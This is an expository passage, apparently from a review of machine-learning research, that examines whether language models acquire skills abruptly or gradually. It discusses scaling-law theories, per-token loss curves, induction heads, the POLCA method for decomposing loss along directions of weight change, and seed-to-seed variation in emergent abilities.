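A small calculation shows how little the aggregate curve reveals about this difference. Take a = 1 again and compare two imaginary networks. In one, the loss on tokens that need skill k falls gradually, as e^(−p_k T). In the other, it stays at its starting value and drops to zero when p_k T reaches π/4. For large T, the average loss of both networks approaches

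(Δ/2) × √(π p₁/T)

The loss curves of the abrupt and gradual networks have the same exponent and the same height. At T = 10,000, each network has about 0.7% of its reducible loss left. The abrupt network has fully learned the first 87 skills and made no progress on the rest. The gradual network has removed 91% of the loss on skill 50, 54% on skill 88 and 14% on skill 200.

The power law comes from the spread of skill frequencies and the rule that rarer skills take proportionally longer to learn. Nam and colleagues derive the exponent for training time from the same two assumptions, and their argument also works for other shapes of individual learning curve. The power law therefore leaves the shape of the individual curves ambiguous, as averages over learners do, and measuring the exponent more precisely would not resolve this.

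Both kinds of theory may also be right about different data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* borrows a model from percolation theory, which studies how randomly linked points join into clusters. In this model, a dataset is either one dominant manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. A network would gradually refine its approximation of the manifold but learn the clusters one after another, as discrete subtasks.

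### Predictions that could separate the theories

One way to test the quantization model is to measure the frequencies of skills directly and compare them with the loss. Michaud and colleagues tried this with the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated how each weight would have to change to improve each prediction. They then grouped tokens with similar changes, on the theory that the model used the same part of the network to predict them. Many of the groups had a recognizable pattern, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

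If each group is a skill, the loss exponent of 0.083 implies that group sizes should fall with rank k as k^(−1.08). The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agreement is encouraging but not very informative, because an uncertainty of 0.2 would allow loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44. Even a perfect match would support only the assumption about how often each skill is needed, which could also be part of a theory in which skills are learned gradually.

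Changing the training data would test learning order more sharply. Under the quantization model, if researchers doubled the frequency of one rare skill, the network should learn it in half the time. Under a strict domino model, the extra examples would help only if they moved the skill ahead of others in the queue. But this experiment wouldn't show how abruptly the network learned the skill either.

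The theories do disagree about the width of individual transitions.

| Account | Time to learn skill k | Relative width, 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model | Proportional to k^(a+1) | Zero |
| Product of two weights | Proportional to k^(a+1) | The same for every skill; 0.32 from a start of one millionth |
| Domino model | Proportional to k | About 0.8/k |
| Gradual exponential learning | Proportional to k^(a+1) | 3.2 for every skill |

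Measuring these widths requires following the loss on single tokens, preferably ones that depend on only one skill. A token that depends on ten skills could improve in ten small steps and look as if the model had learned it gradually. Michaud and colleagues think most tokens in ordinary text depend on several skills. They also say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

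## What the losses of individual tokens show

Researchers can find out how abruptly a language model learns by recording, at every checkpoint, its loss on each token of a text it never trains on. This gives each token its own learning curve. A token here means one occurrence in one context, so "mat" after "The cat sat on the" and "mat" in an advertisement for yoga classes have separate curves.

These records are large and noisy. Chang and colleagues measured the loss on a million tokens at each of 222 checkpoints in five runs, for a total of 1.1 billion losses. There are too many curves to read by eye, so researchers summarise each one with a few numbers, and their choice of numbers limits what they can find.

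### Tokens that improve, stall and get worse

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) measured the perplexity of six models from Meta's OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on about 100,000 tokens from old books. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity from a chosen checkpoint to the end of training. They classed a token as still being learned if the line sloped clearly downwards, as being forgotten if it sloped clearly upwards, and as "stagnated" if it had no clear slope and the token's perplexity started and ended within 5% of its average. Only about 60% of the tokens fit any of these categories, and many of the rest fluctuated too much to classify.

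The tokens that had stagnated after a tenth of training were mostly punctuation and small words such as prepositions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got steadily worse at predicting some other tokens, and Xia and colleagues could not find any linguistic feature that these tokens shared. Larger models also got worse on some of them at first, but then improved. But models of different sizes behaved alike once they had reached the same overall perplexity. A larger model therefore seems to learn much the same things in the same order as a smaller one, and to get further.

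Chang and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters and fitted curves that could rise as well as fall, because the loss on a single token often had several peaks and dips. They counted a token as acquired at the step where its fitted curve first fell halfway from chance to its lowest point, and they measured forgetting by adding up every rise along the curve. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and forgot them less. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves, so the larger peaks and dips are unlikely to be noise.

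The order in which these models learned may explain some of the forgetting. After about 1,000 steps, their predictions were closest to a table of word frequencies. They then resembled tables of two-word sequences, three-word sequences and so on up to five. A model that relies on word frequencies gives "the" a fairly high probability everywhere. When it learns that "the" rarely follows "my", it lowers the probability of "the" after "my", and its loss rises on the rare sentence where "the" does come next. The average loss still falls, because the new prediction is better far more often than it is worse.

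Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, continued training TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured its loss on a separate set of about 320,000 tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *Rho-1* (2024), explains that they fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by the values at the line's two ends.

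| Change in loss | Loss at the end | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 0.2 | Any | 26% |
| Rose by more than 0.2 | Any | 12% |
| Changed by 0.2 or less | At or below the average | 51% |
| Changed by 0.2 or less | Above the average | 11% |

About half of the tokens had little left to learn, and the model got worse on nearly half as many tokens as it improved on. Lin and colleagues suspect that most of the last group are inherently unpredictable, like a stranger's surname. Based on these findings, they trained models only on the tokens that seemed most worth learning. These models reached the same accuracy on mathematics problems as ordinarily trained models, five to ten times faster.

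These studies showed that the losses of individual tokens move in different directions while the average falls, but they measured direction and timing much better than abruptness. A straight line fitted to a token's loss can have the same slope whether the loss fell within a few hundred steps or throughout the run. The halfway point of a curve shows when the loss changed, but not how quickly. Chang and colleagues described many of the changes as sudden but did not measure how long they took.

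### Fitting a transition to every token

Wang and colleagues described each token partly by the width of the change. Their June 2026 study used more than 110 training runs, including those described earlier, and 1,178 days of computing time on A100 chips.

They fitted the loss on each token with the S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, described earlier, in which the loss drops by Δ around a transition time τ with sharpness λ. The sigmoid could also rise, to allow for forgetting. They then tried to reconstruct the slope of the aggregate loss from these fits:

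1. Take the slope of each token's curve. It forms a bump, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse, with its peak at τ and an area equal to Δ.
2. Slide the pulses along the axis until their peaks coincide, and average them to get one standard pulse.
3. Count how many tokens have each transition time.
4. Put a copy of the standard pulse at every transition time and add up the copies. The total is a prediction of how fast the aggregate loss falls at each point.

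In the same way, convolving one animal's burst of improvement with the spread of transition times across a group gives the group's average curve.

When Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens into 40 groups by transition time, the groups' average pulses had very similar shapes. The transition times were heavy-tailed and roughly followed a power law, with many tokens early in training and fewer and fewer later. The predicted slope closely matched the real one whether the horizontal axis was training steps, data or model size. Since the prediction uses the same pulse for every token, its shape comes almost entirely from the transition times. Wang and colleagues conclude that the aggregate loss follows a power law mainly because of when the model learns each token.

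The transitions came in a plausible order. They tended to come first for tokens in books, papers and general web text, and came last for tokens in code and written-out reasoning. They came later for rare tokens than for common ones, as Chang and colleagues also found, and later for tokens that the model could predict only from a long stretch of preceding text.

The analysis gave similar results when repeated with a much smaller model, of 19 million parameters, and several combinations of training text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

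### What the match leaves open

The paper claims that a model learns different tokens at very different times and that it learns each one abruptly. The reconstruction supports the first claim much better than the second.

Suppose the transition times have a density proportional to τ^(−1.1), which would give the aggregate loss an exponent of 0.1, and every drop has the same height. If each token changed instantly, the slope of the aggregate loss would also be proportional to a^(−1.1). If every transition had a relative width of 0.5, so that a token with a transition time of 100,000 steps took 50,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%, the slope would have the same exponent and differ in magnitude by less than 1%. A close match is therefore very weak evidence of how abrupt the transitions are.

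A power law in the aggregate loss may also have a cause that has little to do with the data. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, combined with the usual way of calculating the loss. When one answer is much more likely than the rest, both the loss and the gradients that drive further learning shrink as power laws, and the loss falls with training time with an exponent of one third. Wang and colleagues considered training dynamics in general an unlikely cause, because the same tokens improved at similar times in three runs with different seeds. This is a good argument against random noise, but not against an effect of softmax, which would be the same in every run.

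Direct evidence for abrupt drops has to come from the fits to individual tokens, but a sigmoid fit returns a transition time even if there was no transition. If the loss on a token falls in a straight line from 4 to 2 over 100,000 training steps, the best sigmoid is centred on step 50,000, although nothing special happened then. If the loss only fluctuates, the centre may land wherever a few high values come before a few low ones. Fitted widths and errors would help identify such cases, but Wang and colleagues do not report how well the sigmoids fit individual tokens. The 95.5% to 98.8% range applies only to the aggregate slope.

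They also do not report a typical transition width, either in steps or relative to the transition time. They mark where each transition goes from 10% to 90% complete on plots of 50 tokens, but they chose those tokens for their clear signals. An appendix gives a median sharpness of 0.313, which implies a width of about 14 (4.4/0.313), but it does not name the units. If the unit is 1,000 steps, a typical transition takes 14,000 steps. If it is a hundredth of the run, a typical transition takes 14% of the run, which most people would not call abrupt.

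The similar pulses in the 40 groups suggest that absolute width changes little over training. With a constant width of 14 units, a token learned at 20 units would have a relative width of 0.7, and one learned at 200 units a relative width of 0.07, so only late tokens would look abrupt on a logarithmic axis. The domino model of competing skills predicts a constant absolute width, whereas the model with two weights per skill predicts that width grows in proportion to the transition time. But widely spaced checkpoints could also make the widths look alike, because a fit cannot resolve a transition that happens between two checkpoints.

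Another weakness of the pulse-shape comparison is that Wang and colleagues compared averages over many tokens. The average pulses for code, mathematics and five other kinds of text were almost identical in shape, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. But two groups with the same mixture of narrow and broad transitions would have identical averages. Lining up noisy records at a fitted change can also sharpen the average, as it did with Harris's simulated rats. Fitting a sigmoid is less vulnerable to this than searching for the single largest jump, because the fit uses the whole record.

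The median drop in loss is more informative. It was 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^0.815, or about 2.3. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.2 before such a drop would give it about 0.45 afterwards. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the word "learned" suggests.

Some tokens never go through a transition. Wang and colleagues have a category for unlearned tokens but do not say how many tokens of ordinary text belong in it. In one of their experiments with artificial data, only 5,955 of 10,000 examples had transitions within the range of the checkpoints in both runs they compared.

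*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a study of the open language model OLMo-2, reports that the losses of individual tokens are often noisy and share no obvious form, but that a power law fits a substantial fraction of them well. This conflicts with the conclusion of Wang and colleagues, who rejected the idea that single tokens follow power laws. Both findings could be partly right, because a noisy curve that drops early and then flattens out can resemble either a power law or a sigmoid. Deciding between them would require fitting both formulas to the same tokens, with a penalty for the sigmoid's extra parameters, and testing the fits on held-out checkpoints. According to both studies, the clean power law of the aggregate loss comes from averaging many tokens that behave differently.

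### Arithmetic with a known difficulty

Wang and colleagues found better evidence for steps in an artificial task whose difficulty they controlled. They trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. The arithmetic was modulo 23, so numbers wrapped around like hours on a clock and there were only 23 possible answers. They computed the loss only on the answer. Guessing gives a loss of ln 23, or about 3.1. On most examples, the loss stayed near that level, dropped within a limited part of the run, and then remained close to zero.

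When all ten lengths were equally common in the training data, the aggregate loss fell in almost a straight line, with no clear power law. So the mixture of difficulties affected the shape of the aggregate curve, as the theory predicts. The transformer also learned shorter expressions first, which the simplest version of the quantization model cannot explain, because in that version frequency alone sets the order of learning.

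These curves are clean partly because each example has one right answer and no partial credit, much like the parity problems used to test the quantization model.

### Training on tokens as they become learnable

If transition times are real, choosing text that a model is just about to learn should speed up training. Wang and colleagues tested this with models of 290 million parameters. They trained one model as a reference and estimated transition times for a billion candidate tokens. They ranked passages by the share of their tokens that had transition times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000, they trained with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

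The gain shows that the estimated times carry useful information, but it does not depend on the tokens changing abruptly. A passage whose loss is falling steeply during those steps is worth more training whether its tokens improve in jumps or gradually. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted each passage's loss with a smooth power law, predicted which passages would improve most soon and kept adjusting the mixture accordingly. Training was about 1.12 times as fast, nearly the same gain, although the formula contained no jumps.

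The arithmetic task gave much larger gains. Wang and colleagues moved a tenth of the training data from expressions that the model had learned early to those that it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 times as fast when they did this a quarter of the way through training, and 5.6 times as fast at three quarters. The transitions happened earlier but were not consistently sharper. Changing the data and checking whether the transition times move is a more direct test than matching the slope of an aggregate curve, although the skills in this task are far tidier than those in language.

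### One skill or several

The loss on a token that depends on several skills can seem to fall gradually even if the model learns each skill in a jump. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* borrows the terms "monogenic" and "polygenic" from genetics, where they describe traits that depend on one gene or on many. A monogenic token depends on one skill, so its loss should fall in a single drop, while a polygenic token depends on several, so its loss should fall in several smaller drops.

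Suppose the next word in a story is "otter" and, for simplicity, that a model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidate words. An untrained model has 50,000 candidates. Learning some grammar might reduce them to 5,000 nouns, learning to follow the topic might reduce those to 50 animals, and learning to use a detail from an earlier page might leave two. The loss would fall from 10.8 to 8.5, then to 3.9, then to 0.7. If the model learned these skills at widely separated times, its loss on "otter" would have three drops, and a single sigmoid would not describe any of them properly.

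Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens with Pythia models of different sizes. In the many curves they looked through, some tokens had one sharp drop, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They took this to mean that, if the model's skills are discrete, most tokens are polygenic, meaning that several skills help predict them. Losses near zero were the most common, but the rest did not form a second cluster. A second cluster might appear if each token were either learned or unlearned. Its absence is only weak evidence against learning in steps, since tokens can have very different losses before a model learns them.

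Wang and colleagues emphasise one main transition per token, while Michaud and colleagues emphasise gradual or repeated improvement. Much of the apparent conflict comes from their methods. Wang and colleagues fitted sigmoids, which have only one transition, so a series of drops is reduced to a single broad one. Michaud and colleagues looked for several drops by eye, but they had only seven model sizes, spaced on average by a factor of about 2.6, so they could not tell whether a drop between neighbouring sizes was sharp on a finer scale. They also had only one run at each size, and they warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

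Researchers also disagree about how skills combine. In an appendix on why transition times might follow a power law, Wang and colleagues assume that a model can predict a token well only once it has learned every pattern that the token depends on. The loss on that token then drops once, when the model learns the last pattern, even if the token requires ten skills. For what Michaud calls a polygenic token, each skill improves the prediction on its own. The first assumption suits the answer to a long calculation, and the second suits "otter". Ordinary text contains both kinds of token, and nobody has established how common each is. The fitted widths would give some evidence, but a broad transition could be one slow change or many quick ones, and telling these apart requires splitting the loss on a single token further.

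### From a token to an ability

A sharp drop in the loss on one token does not prove that the model has gained a new ability. A model might predict the answer to "17 × 24 =" because it has learned to multiply or because it has memorised that particular product. To tell which, a researcher would need to check many similar problems that do not appear in the training text and see whether the loss fell on all of them at about the same time.

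The loss on the correct answer can also fall without the model preferring that answer. Xia and colleagues examined 74 sets of multiple-choice questions and found that larger models gave lower perplexity to the wrong options as well as the right ones. If the loss on the right option falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while the loss on a wrong one falls from 2.8 to 1.9, the model still prefers the wrong one. Performance improved when the probabilities of the right and wrong options diverged. A useful measure of an ability therefore has to include the loss on tempting wrong answers, which ordinary held-out text does not contain.

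Researchers also measure each token's loss with the true preceding text as context. Even if the model gives the correct token a low probability, that token still appears in the context for the next prediction. A model that writes a proof or a program has to continue from its own mistakes, so low losses on a finished solution do not guarantee that the model could produce one.

Xia and colleagues also followed six tasks on which the final scores stayed low up to some model size and then rose sharply. During the training of individual models, scores varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next but improved gradually overall. On these tasks, at least, models acquired the ability gradually even though it appeared abruptly when comparing models of different sizes.

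## Splitting one example's loss by direction of weight change

A few changes in a language model affect so many tokens at once that they are visible in its aggregate loss. The best-known case is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues documented in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) after following 34 transformers through training. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head is one that continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the token before it. The induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

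On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models suddenly became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues measured the change by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. At first, the loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. The gap grew to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same window, and the aggregate loss fell faster for a while, leaving a visible bump in its curve. The window was only 1% to 2% of a large model's training, but the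 total amount of training doubled within it, so the change was less sudden in relative terms.

The evidence that induction heads caused the improvement is strong in small models. Removing them from attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of a longer passage. One-layer models, which cannot normally form the two-step circuit, never improved much until Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough. For large models, they had only correlations, some based on 15 checkpoints.

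### The acquisition of syntax

BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* describes an abrupt two-stage fall in its loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. First, some attention heads began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" from ungrammatical versions ending in "himself". Both changes remained abrupt when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones.

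The researchers then added a penalty for heads that linked related words. After 300,000 steps, the penalised models chose the grammatical sentence 62% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. So grammatical ability depended on these links or on something closely tied to them. But among 25 ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, those with stronger links were no better at grammar.

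The penalised models also showed how a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt improvements. The researchers tested how well each model filled in a missing word from short contexts of different lengths. An ordinary model improved abruptly at every length at about the same time, and its loss dropped steeply. A penalised model also improved abruptly, but at one length after another, starting with the longest, and its loss fell smoothly. However, the researchers saved fewer checkpoints around the ordinary model's drop, which could make separate changes look simultaneous.

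### How POLCA divides up the loss

Looking at tokens one by one would not always reveal such jumps, since many tokens depend on several skills. To get the hundreds digit of 367 + 285, a model must add 3 and 2 and carry a 1 from the tens, and it may learn to add and to carry at different times.

Kangaslahti and colleagues try to tell such skills apart by looking at how the weights moved. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would change if that weight increased. Curvature is how fast the slope changes as the weights move. A direction is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions, for example raising one weight by 2 for every 1 that another falls.

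Some evidence suggests that a skill may involve only a few directions of weight change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of its weight space, and found that 3 of them account for the emergence of an induction head. Nobody has shown that the same is true of skills in general.

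The method, called POLCA, builds on an earlier one from Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, who multiplied the slope for each weight by the distance that weight moved. The product estimates how much of the change in loss came from that weight. POLCA does this for directions instead of single weights, and for each token separately:

1. At regular intervals during training, find the direction in which the aggregate loss has the highest curvature, leaving out directions already chosen.
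2. Between each pair of checkpoints, estimate how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Add up these amounts over training. Each token now has one curve per direction, its "projected loss".
4. Drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, drop the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
5. Group the remaining tokens whose curves have similar shapes, separately for each direction.

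Step 2 uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there:

change in a token's loss ≈ sum over directions of (g × d + ½ × c × d²)

Here d is the distance the weights moved along a direction, g is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and c is its curvature. If g = −2, c = 4 and d = 0.1, that direction contributes −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18 to the change in the token's loss. Calculating c for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the aggregate loss.

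### Carrying in three-digit addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed its loss on 5,000 answer digits, using 50 directions of weight change. The ones, tens, hundreds and thousands digits had clearly different loss curves, so grouping digits by their ordinary loss recovered their position but not whether they involved a carry. Even the group with the highest share of carries had only 51%, close to the roughly 47% expected for tens and hundreds digits when the numbers are random.

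They also counted "hidden breakthroughs", using the formula for the sharpest bend in a curve. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the sharpest bend for its tokens comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the aggregate loss had levelled off.

| What they grouped tokens by | Highest share of carrying examples in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
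| Contributions of 50 single weights (LCA) | 79% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions, ignoring movement | 66% | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Comparing 97% with 51% somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage, because the 97% is the best result from up to 50 directions and the 51% comes from a single grouping. But POLCA's second and third best groups were also at least 90% pure, and LCA did worse even though it also had 50 attempts. So POLCA seems to detect carrying that the ordinary loss does not reveal. Two tokens can have the same loss but rely on different weights, in which case their slopes will differ.

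Dropping the tokens whose projected loss rises may partly sort the tokens before the grouping begins. If movement along a direction helps with carrying and harms digits that need no carry, this step removes most of the digits without a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report what share of the remaining tokens needed a carry.

Random directions revealed the carrying skill almost as well as the chosen ones, so high curvature isn't essential for identifying a skill. But they revealed hardly any hidden breakthroughs, so the 35.5% depends heavily on the choice of directions, as Kangaslahti and colleagues also think.

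The 35.5% figure is also weaker evidence of abruptness than it sounds, because the formula does not check how sharp the bend is. If a curve only fluctuated at random over the 10,000 steps of this run, its sharpest bend would fall on average around step 5,000, and the group would count as having a hidden breakthrough. The low figure for random directions shows that this does not happen everywhere. But fluctuations are likely to be larger along directions of high curvature, because the loss is most sensitive to movement there and the weights also tend to swing back and forth. Measuring the size and width of each jump would help distinguish breakthroughs from fluctuations.

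### Grammar in Wikipedia

The second experiment used a transformer with 40 million parameters, trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions and dropped 4 along which the average projected loss rose. For 22 of the remaining 26, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that come just after a punctuation mark. They refined the descriptions by reading the ten most typical examples in a group. In one group, "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. The projected loss for this group fell suddenly, while its ordinary loss fell smoothly. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss revealed only early breakthroughs and one fairly simple skill, continuing a noun that is split into several tokens.

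For ordinary text, unlike for carrying, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A group got a simple description if one or two parts of speech made up 70% of its tokens at the predicted position or at one of the three before it. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not say how often random directions would produce groups that pass this test, or what share of the groups had hidden breakthroughs. The experiment shows that POLCA can find recognisable patterns in ordinary text, but not how common hidden breakthroughs are in it.

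### Contributions that cancel

Along one direction, the projected loss on noun phrases that rename something just mentioned ("my brother, a doctor") moved in the opposite way to the projected loss on similar phrases in lists. Changes in a single token's loss can also offset each other across directions. If its projected loss falls by 0.5 along one direction and rises by 0.5 along another at the same time, its actual loss does not change, and neither does the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

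Cancellation is normal in training. Lan and colleagues found that on a typical step barely more than half of a network's weights moved in a direction that reduced the loss, and that most weights alternated between helping and hurting. POLCA dropped an average of 47% of tokens per direction in the addition experiment and 53% in the Wikipedia experiment because their projected loss rose. A rise means that movement along the direction made the prediction worse, so dropping those tokens leaves out the movement's harmful effects. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead interpret the large share of dropped tokens as a sign that any given direction is irrelevant to many examples.

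Contributions can even appear or vanish depending on the directions chosen. Suppose a training step raises two weights by 1 each, and a token's loss falls by 1 for each unit of the first weight and rises by 1 for each unit of the second. Splitting the loss change by weight gives a decrease of 1 from the first and an increase of 1 from the second. The same change can also be split along two other directions, one in which both weights rise together and one in which the first rises as the second falls. The step moved only along the first of these directions, where the loss is flat, so both contributions are zero. Both splits correctly describe the same step.

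Directions of high curvature were chosen for a good reason. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reports that the gradient soon lies mostly within a few of them, equal in number to the possible answers. But a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so 30 directions may cover only a small part of its learning. Also, according to *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, earlier work showed that updates within the directions of highest curvature do not meaningfully reduce the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues anticipated this, so they add new directions throughout training and drop those along which the average loss rises. They do not report how much of the total fall in loss their directions account for.

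### Whether a hidden jump is a new capability

A change inside a model can matter before it affects the loss. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes networks learning parity whose loss improved only once the relevant weights outgrew all the irrelevant ones. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition. They could read some of the carries from the models' internal activity while the loss was still nearly flat. Removing this information from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The finished model therefore used the carries, but this does not show that they were useful to the earlier model, which still couldn't add.

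A further experiment came closer to showing an unused ability. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 31. Over a period fixed in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% in all 20 runs, while accuracy on new problems rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a separate output layer to each network's internal features, using only the training problems. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new problems more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. During those updates the network could not do the task, but replacing its last layer could have enabled it to.

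Whether a hidden change counts as a capability depends on what a tester is allowed to do to the model. If the change affects no answer on any input, and no small adjustment brings the ability out, it is better described as a change in how the model works. POLCA's jumps have not yet been shown to affect answers or to reflect an ability that a small adjustment could bring out. The loss on carrying examples fell more smoothly than their projected loss, so judging by its answers, the model appears to have learned carrying more gradually than the projected curves suggest.

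A direct test would move a late checkpoint's weights back along one direction to where they were before the jump. If the model then failed at carrying but still added correctly when no carry was needed, that would show that it needs the change along that direction to carry. Researchers already run comparable tests by removing internal features or patching attention patterns from one model into another. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their models.

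### Limits of scale

Both of Kangaslahti and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards, and two parts of their method, POLCA, require substantial computing resources as models grow. Finding directions of high curvature takes repeated calculations over the whole network, and POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints. They calculated contributions every 20 steps for addition and every 200 for Wikipedia.

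Wide spacing also makes the contributions less accurate. Lan and colleagues found that multiplying slope by movement was often inaccurate even over a single step, because the slope changes along the way. They therefore calculated extra slopes at intermediate points. POLCA uses one slope and an estimated curvature to cover many steps, and it does so in directions chosen because the slope changes fastest along them.

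Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that directions that take less compute to find would allow larger experiments with little loss of quality. Their results with random directions support this for identifying skills, but not for finding late jumps.

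## Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Psychologists got their best evidence about sudden learning by following individual animals. The closest counterpart in machine learning is to follow individual training runs that share the same model design, training text and settings, except for the random seed. Most of the individual curves discussed so far track tokens or skills within a single model. They can show that the model learned something abruptly, but not whether another model would have learned it at the same point, or at all.

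Training runs that differ only in their random seed are better controlled than a group of rats. Rats differ in their genes, appetites and earlier experiences, whereas the seed changes only a model's starting weights and the order and grouping of its training text. Testing a checkpoint also doesn't change it, so researchers can test it as often as they like. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of the open Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

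Repeating training runs is expensive, so a graph of ability against model size usually has one run per size. If a larger model can do a task and a smaller one can't, the difference may be due to their sizes or their random seeds.

### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how much chance matters by training small transformers with 250 seeds per model size on a counting task and 200 per size on addition. In the counting task, a model is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The researchers trained these models on sequences of up to length 30 and tested them at length 60. For addition, they trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them at 40. A high score therefore required a procedure that still worked on problems longer than any in training.

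At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of runs scoring high, another scoring low and few in between. Zhao and colleagues then drew a conventional graph for each seed number, with one run per size. Some seeds gave a nearly straight line and others a sudden jump. To rank the graphs, the researchers divided each one's total rise by the median change between neighbouring sizes. A score that rises by 0.23 four times in a row gets 4, and one that rises by 0.02, 0.02, 0.85 and 0.02 gets about 46.

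Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights at different model sizes, so each point on these graphs is an independent random draw rather than the same model made larger. A jump appears when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

The mean over all runs can rise smoothly with model size if, for example, successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

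| Share of runs that succeed | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 30.5% | 39% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped in this way while the mean rose more smoothly. A researcher who trains one model per size will usually get something close to the most common score and see a jump, even if the chance of success has risen only a little. Single runs can also make a larger model look worse than a smaller one. In the table, there is a 16% chance that a run at the second size succeeds and one at the third size fails.

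On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as Zhao and colleagues widened the network while keeping the number of layers fixed. Accuracy among runs that scored above 50% kept rising throughout. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

An answer counted as correct only if every token was right, and a threshold that strict can split runs into clusters even when they differ gradually. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded a measure with no threshold, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer, averaged over all problems. The addition runs still fell into two clusters. In the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a broad hump at high loss.

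### The smallest size that can learn and the size that usually does

In the addition experiment, the first high-scoring runs appeared when the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Their scores formed a separate cluster from the start instead of gradually rising above those of the failed runs. Success became the most common result only at a larger size. Someone who trained a single model between those two sizes would probably see it fail and conclude that it was too small.

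Zhao and colleagues call the smaller size the minimum capacity for the task. In the clearest case, counting with one layer, every run at every width was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on but failed at double the length. A finite number of failures can't prove that success is impossible, though. If 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%. If a tenth of runs would succeed at some size, a researcher who trains only ten has a 35% chance of seeing none of them succeed.

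### Partly reinitialised language models

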